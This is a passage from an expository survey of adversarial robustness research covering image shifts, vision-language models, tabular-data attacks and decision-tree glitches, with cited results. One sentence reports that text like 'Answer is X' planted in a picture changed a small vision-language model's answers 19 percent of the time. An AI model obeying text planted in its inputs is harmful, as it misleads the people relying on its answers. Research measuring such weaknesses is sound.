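Because the edits transferred poorly between models, Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a defence in which three or five models with different embedding lengths vote on the label. These groups labelled 64 to 86 percent of the edited reviews correctly. An attacker who could query the whole group would be a harder test, since they could search for words that fool most of its models.

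### Moving a picture by one pixel

The closest image counterpart of a rule-based text edit is a small shift, rotation or change of size, which a slight camera movement can cause. A shift changes many pixel values, but not in directions chosen to exploit the model's weights, so the √d calculation gives no reason to expect much damage.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture and were the standard image classifiers of the time. When they moved the frame of 1,000 ordinary photographs by one pixel, five of the six networks changed their labels in 5 to 14 percent of cases. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the rate reached about 30 percent. They used the same shift for every picture and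 did not search for one that would change the label.

Part of the cause is that many layers save computation by keeping only some of the positions they examine, for example every second one. Suppose a layer keeps only even-numbered positions and detects an eye only when it is exactly in the centre of the area being examined. The layer keeps the signal from an eye at position 10, but loses it if the picture shifts by one pixel and the eye moves to position 11. By its last layers, one of the networks kept only every 60th position in each direction, so its answer was guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. A small network that kept every position was completely unaffected by shifts, but this takes too much computation for large pictures. Similarly, a tokenizer can split a word into quite different pieces after one letter changes.

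Training coverage is the other part of the cause. Random cropping had given the networks many shifted examples during training, but photographers tend to put the subject in the centre at a familiar size, so the networks learned to ignore shifts mainly in pictures of that kind. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test picture resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. A shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones up to about 30 percent of the time. Unusual pictures may also be harder to classify, but this result fits the coverage explanation better than Haller and colleagues' comparison of topics did for text.

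Training on much larger image sets reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the frame within a slightly larger photograph, so that a strip of the scene disappeared on one side and a new strip appeared on the other. They compared ResNet-50 with OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two newer models trained on far more images. The table shows how often the label changed after a random shift and after the most damaging one.

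| Labels changed (percent) | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 15.8 |

OpenCLIP was trained on two billion images but was no more stable than ResNet-50. There are few shifts to choose from, so searching for the most harmful one made the damage only two to four times worse, a much smaller increase than with synonym swaps or pixel noise.

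Shifman and Weiss also found a repair that needs no retraining. A program scores every possible crop of a picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. A picture and its shifted version usually share the same best crop, so the network receives the same input. With this repair, the most damaging one-pixel shift changed only 1.2 percent of DINOv2's labels, while accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent. A spelling checker placed in front of a language model works on the same principle, since it can turn a misspelled prompt back into the original.

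### Current models that answer questions about pictures

Many vision models now combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 560 pictures. They shifted each picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the strip cut off at one edge to the opposite edge, and rotated it by 30 degrees in each direction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, with similar edits and a different set of questions.

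| Answers changed (percent) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a single shift | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| By at least one of the shifts | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| By a single rotation | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| By at least one of the rotations | 15 | 16 | 17 |

If each of eight shifts had independently changed 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, about 49 percent of the pictures would have been affected at least once. Only 19 percent were, so the changes were concentrated on a minority of pictures. GPT-4o also changed 8 percent of its answers after each of the other edits, which were resizing, padding and cropping. These similar rates suggest that some of the changes had nothing to do with the edits. The researchers turned off random sampling, but a commercial model's answers can still vary a little between runs.

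These percentages include answers that changed from wrong to right. In Wani and colleagues' experiment, shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so average accuracy changed little. A rotation can also change the correct answer to a question about direction, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated such questions from the rest and found that rotation changed the answers to them more often, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same.

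Wani and colleagues compared several sizes of model from three families and found that larger models were more accurate but no steadier. Written instructions inside the picture had a much bigger effect than shifts. For Qwen3-VL-2B, text such as "Answer is X" changed 19 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for a random string and 4 percent for an empty box. The model was evidently affected by the wording as well as by having part of the picture covered.

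Rosenfeld and colleagues also edited the questions, which allows a comparison of text and images within a single model. Another language model wrote ten rewordings of each question. For 33 percent of the items, at least one rewording changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer. At least one of 27 edits to the picture changed the answer for 29 percent, or 36 percent by another count in the same paper. Text was therefore not much more fragile than images. It took fewer rewordings than picture edits to change a similar share of answers, but a reworded question differs more from the original than a picture moved by a few pixels, and some rewordings may have changed what was being asked.

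The items that were unstable under rewording also tended to be unstable under edits to the picture. Controlling for the model's confidence removed about 72 percent of this overlap, by the researchers' measure. When the model's confidence in an answer was low, either kind of edit could change it. Similarly, typos in Yu and colleagues' experiments mainly changed answers with a small lead. The model was correct on 89 percent of the items whose answers survived every edit to both the picture and the wording, compared with 79 percent of all items.

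## Models of tabular data under small changes

A search can fool many models of tabular data by altering some of the numbers in a row. A row usually has only a few dozen coordinates, compared with a million for a 20-word text in one-hot form, which suggests that high input dimension is not the main cause of brittleness. Changes that don't affect a table's meaning, such as reordering the columns, have almost no effect on traditional table models but do affect language models that read tables as text.

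### Which edits a row allows

All the pixels in a picture use the same scale, but a loan application may contain dollars, months, percentages and yes/no answers. Researchers therefore usually rescale each column to run from 0 to 1. Even after rescaling, many small edits produce a row that could not occur in real data.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of constraint. An applicant can't change some columns. Each column has a minimum and a maximum, which *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) takes from the training data. Each column also has a type, so the number of accounts must be a whole number. Some columns depend on others; for example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

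Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give another example from loans by the company Lending Club. The instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

The table applies this to an invented loan with monthly payments.

| Column | Original | Allowed edit | Forbidden edit |
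|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (dollars) | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Monthly interest (percent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Term (months) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Instalment (dollars) | 332.14 | 325.50 | 332.14 |

The forbidden row changes only one column, so it is closer to the original than the allowed row is. But its instalment is $6.64 too high for the loan, so a simple check would reject it.

The allowed edit doesn't strictly preserve meaning either, since a smaller loan is slightly easier to repay. The label records whether the borrower repaid the original loan, and nobody can observe whether they would have repaid one of $9,800. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) assume that a row close enough to the original keeps its label. For text, human judges can at least compare the two versions.

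### Attacks on five tables

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced the benchmark TabularBench, which uses a two-stage attack. The first stage uses the model's derivatives to change a row so that the model moves towards a wrong answer, with a penalty for each broken constraint. In the forbidden row above, the penalty would reflect the $6.64 discrepancy. The second stage is a genetic algorithm that starts from copies of the original row and favours rows that mislead the model, stay close to the original and obey the constraints.

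An attack's results depend heavily on whether it respects the constraints. In the 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, an attack designed for images changed a neural network's answer for 22.2 percent of the loans, but none of the edited rows was valid. A genetic search that respected the constraints found valid edits for 97.5 percent of the loans.

TabularBench covers five neural networks: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. The researchers attacked only examples from the class that mattered most in each task, such as phishing addresses or unpaid loans. The table shows the five networks' average accuracy on that class after ordinary training.

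| Task | Columns | Rows | Before attack (percent) | After attack | Range after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 28 | 1,220,092 | 67.7 | 12.9 | 0–54 |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 11,430 | 93.4 | 27.6 | 9–58 |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 91,713 | 76.6 | 42.5 | 5–61 |
| Traffic from hijacked computers | 756 | 198,128 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 0–95 |
| Malicious software | 24,222 | 17,584 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 93–97 |

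The more columns a table had, the less damage the attack did, which is the opposite of what the explanation based on dimension predicts. But five tables are few, and they differ in other ways:

- Many loans were probably borderline cases, because the networks got only about two thirds of the unpaid ones right even before the attack.
- In the network traffic data, the attacker could not change 324 of the 756 columns.
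- The attacker could move a row by a total distance of at most 0.5. If the columns run from 0 to 1, switching a single yes/no column takes a distance of 1. This may explain why the attack barely affected the malware models, whose columns include many yes/no entries.
- The genetic search ran for 100 rounds on every table, although a larger table offers more combinations to try.

Because the total distance is fixed, this test also can't confirm or refute the √d argument for images, which assumes that an attacker can change every value by a fixed amount. The limit isn't especially small, since an attacker could use all of it to move one column's value across half its range.

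The type of model mattered at least as much as the number of columns. On the network traffic data, TabTransformer's accuracy stayed at 95.3 percent, while TabNet's fell from 96.0 percent to zero.

The loan results also show that a large training set is not enough to make a model robust. The networks learned from about 915,000 loans, far more rows than for any other task, yet did worst under attack. Even that many loans cover few of the possible combinations of values. Dividing each of 28 columns into a lower and an upper half gives 2^28, or 268 million, combinations, and 915,000 loans can fill at most 0.3 percent of them, though many of the combinations are unrealistic, as with text.

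### Robust training

Training on attacked rows helped tabular models much more than it helped BERT against TextFooler. It raised average accuracy after the attack from 27.6 to 72.9 percent for phishing addresses and from 42.5 to 57.5 percent for intensive care, possibly because a table with a few dozen columns allows fewer kinds of edits than a vocabulary full of synonyms, so training can cover more of them.

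The loan results were less consistent. Accuracy after the attack rose from 7.9 to 70.3 percent for TabTransformer, but only from 2.4 to 10.4 percent for VIME. Training failed altogether for two networks. STG's accuracy on unedited unpaid loans fell from 66.4 to 15.6 percent, and TabNet's fell to zero. Some of the successes may be misleading because the figures cover only one class, so a model that labelled every address as phishing would score 100 percent before and after any attack.

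The researchers also generated artificial rows, 100 times as many as each original table contained. When the training data included no attacked rows, some kinds of artificial data made the networks more robust and others made them less robust. The simplest method, which combined half the columns of one real row with half the columns of another from the same class, was among the best. Additional data can therefore help, but which rows are added matters more than how many.

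### Edits that stand out

A person can see whether an altered photograph still looks normal, but this is harder to judge for a row of numbers. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measures how many columns an edit changes, how far it moves the row, whether the row becomes an outlier, and how much the edit alters columns that normally vary little. It tests five attacks on 11 tables with 5 to 105 columns.

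Three of the attacks limit how much each column can change. On tables with only numbers, these usually altered 80 to 100 percent of the columns, and on most tables they turned nearly every row into an outlier. The DeepFool attack, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes, was harder to spot. On a particle-physics table with 28 columns, it altered 17 to 24 percent of the columns and turned at most a quarter of the rows into outliers.

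None of the five attacks enforced relations between columns. In a census table, eight attributes such as marital status took up 99 yes/no columns. Changing an attribute's value should switch one column off and another on, so a valid edit can alter at most 16 of the 99. One attack altered about half of them, producing records that listed people as partly married and partly divorced.

The success rates also include rows that the model had already misclassified. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, was 63.7 percent accurate on the particle-physics data, so an attack that changed nothing would have been counted as a success about 36 percent of the time. The measurements of how noticeable the edits are don't have this problem, and they suggest that a bank could catch many of the cruder attacks by checking for outliers.

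### Jumps in decision trees

Many models of tabular data are decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the applicant's income is at most $30,000, and the results determine a fixed score. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Its output stays constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so an extra dollar of income can change the result, even if income is the only column in the table.

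Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, searched for the smallest change that would make an ensemble give a wrong answer. They measured each change by the largest change to any one feature, as a share of that feature's range. The last column of the table shows the average.

| Data | Columns | Training rows | Trees | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
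| Breast cancer | 10 | 546 | 4 | 0.215 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 614 | 20 | 0.060 |
| RNA | 8 | 59,535 | 80 | 0.053 |
| Particle physics | 28 | 10,500,000 | 300 | 0.014 |
| Web spam | 254 | 300,000 | 100 | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 60,000 | 200 | 0.072 |

The number of columns doesn't predict robustness well here either. The particle-physics model had the most training data, but the smallest changes were enough to make it answer wrongly, averaging 1.4 percent of a column's range. Its 300 trees, each up to eight levels deep, could contain 76,500 thresholds, or about 2,700 per column, while the breast-cancer model could have only about 25 per column. A large dataset allows developers to fit a more detailed model, which may have more thresholds close to any given row. The particle-physics task was also harder, and the model's accuracy was only 76 percent.

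Chen and colleagues made decision trees more robust by changing how training picks thresholds. Suppose one threshold sorts eight of ten rows correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker could push them all to the wrong side. Another sorts only seven correctly, but the attacker can't push any of those seven across it. Ordinary training picks the first threshold, while robust training picks the second. For handwritten digits, robust training raised the change needed to cause an error from 0.072 to 0.373 without lowering accuracy. For particle physics, the change needed rose only from 0.014 to 0.022, and accuracy fell from 76.0 to 70.9 percent.

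A cut-off has to fall somewhere, so a jump in a model's output isn't always a fault. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for places where the output jumps and then jumps back. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept an otherwise identical student with 8.65. In a breast-cancer model, they found a case where the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of the cells' shape increased slightly. Three cancer specialists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

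Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches occur where training data are missing, but they have not tested this. Their results for single jumps suggest that missing data are only part of the cause. They checked 2,200 test rows from a table with 22 columns and found 258 where a change of at most 0.004 reversed the model's label. Of these, 86 had too few training rows nearby to compare. Another 35 had nearby training rows with different labels, so a boundary there made sense. In the other 137, the model's label reversed even though all the nearby training rows had the same label.

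*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and counts those in which a small change to chosen columns can reverse the model's answer. This count gives a better idea of how common such reversals are than a single example can, although some regions may contain no realistic rows.

### Pretrained table models

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. Given labelled rows and a new row, they predict the new row's label without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested both models with the attack from TabularBench and compared them with STG and two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forest.

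| Accuracy before → after attack (percent) | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

Pretraining on many tables did not make these models clearly more robust than XGBoost. The comparison may overstate the robustness of tree ensembles, because the first stage of the attack needs derivatives, which trees don't have.

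Giving the pretrained models 10,000 labelled rows instead of 1,000 generally made little difference to their robustness, and on the loan data it made TabPFN much less robust. Replacing some of the labelled rows with attacked ones worked better, raising accuracy after the attack on the loan data from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 percent. The kind of data mattered more than the amount, as it did with the artificial rows in TabularBench.

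### Reordered columns and tables written as text

These attacks search for a damaging edit to each row, as TextFooler does for each text, so their results are not comparable to those for random typos. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes how to find a single change that misleads a model on many rows. This is closer to a rule-based edit, but it still requires a search for a harmful change. Reordering the columns requires no search and does not change a row's meaning.

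In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested such changes on artificial data. Each row had ten numbers, and the value to predict was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, both since superseded, received the rows as text, with the labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows how much the average error rose or fell when the researchers renamed the columns from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on, shuffled the columns, or reordered the examples.

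| Change in average error (percent) | Column names | Column order | Row order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | 82.1 | 1.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 5.8 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 10 examples | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| TabPFN, 500 examples | – | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Random forest, 4,000 examples | – | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The random forest was almost unaffected. Training it again on the same data with a different random starting point changed its error by 0.14 percent, about as much as reordering the rows did. TabPFN is designed to make the order of rows and columns irrelevant, but the order still had some effect.

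The largest figures for GPT-4o-mini come from a model that had barely learned the task. Even with 500 examples, its average error was 0.78, about ten times that of linear regression. The language-model figures also come from a single dataset, while those for TabPFN and the random forest are averages over 100 datasets. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini further on 4,000 rows, its error fell to 0.13. Renaming the columns then changed the error by only 2.4 percent and shuffling them by 3.2 percent, still far more than for the random forest.

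Writing a table as text makes the names and order of the columns part of the input, and makes the input much longer. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "0.1875" into "0", ".", "187" and "5", so a number with 15 decimal places would take about seven tokens. Ten such numbers would take about 70 tokens, or 14 million one-hot coordinates, not counting the column names. Llama gave more weight to the first and last examples in the prompt, and to the first and last columns within each example. Liu and colleagues consider this uneven weighting a plausible cause of the sensitivity to order, but they did not test whether evening out the weights would remove it.

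Telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order helped only sometimes. With ten examples, the effect of reversing their order fell from 69 to 44 percent, but with 500 examples it grew from 2 to 6 percent.

Real column names carry meaning, so a model may have good reason to respond when they change. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines this for TabLLM, a method that has a language model classify table rows written as text. On a credit dataset, the names affected the model's predictions without clearly improving them. The model scored 0.09 higher with the original names than with altered ones, but another 0.13 higher when it received only the values, without names or the surrounding sentence template.
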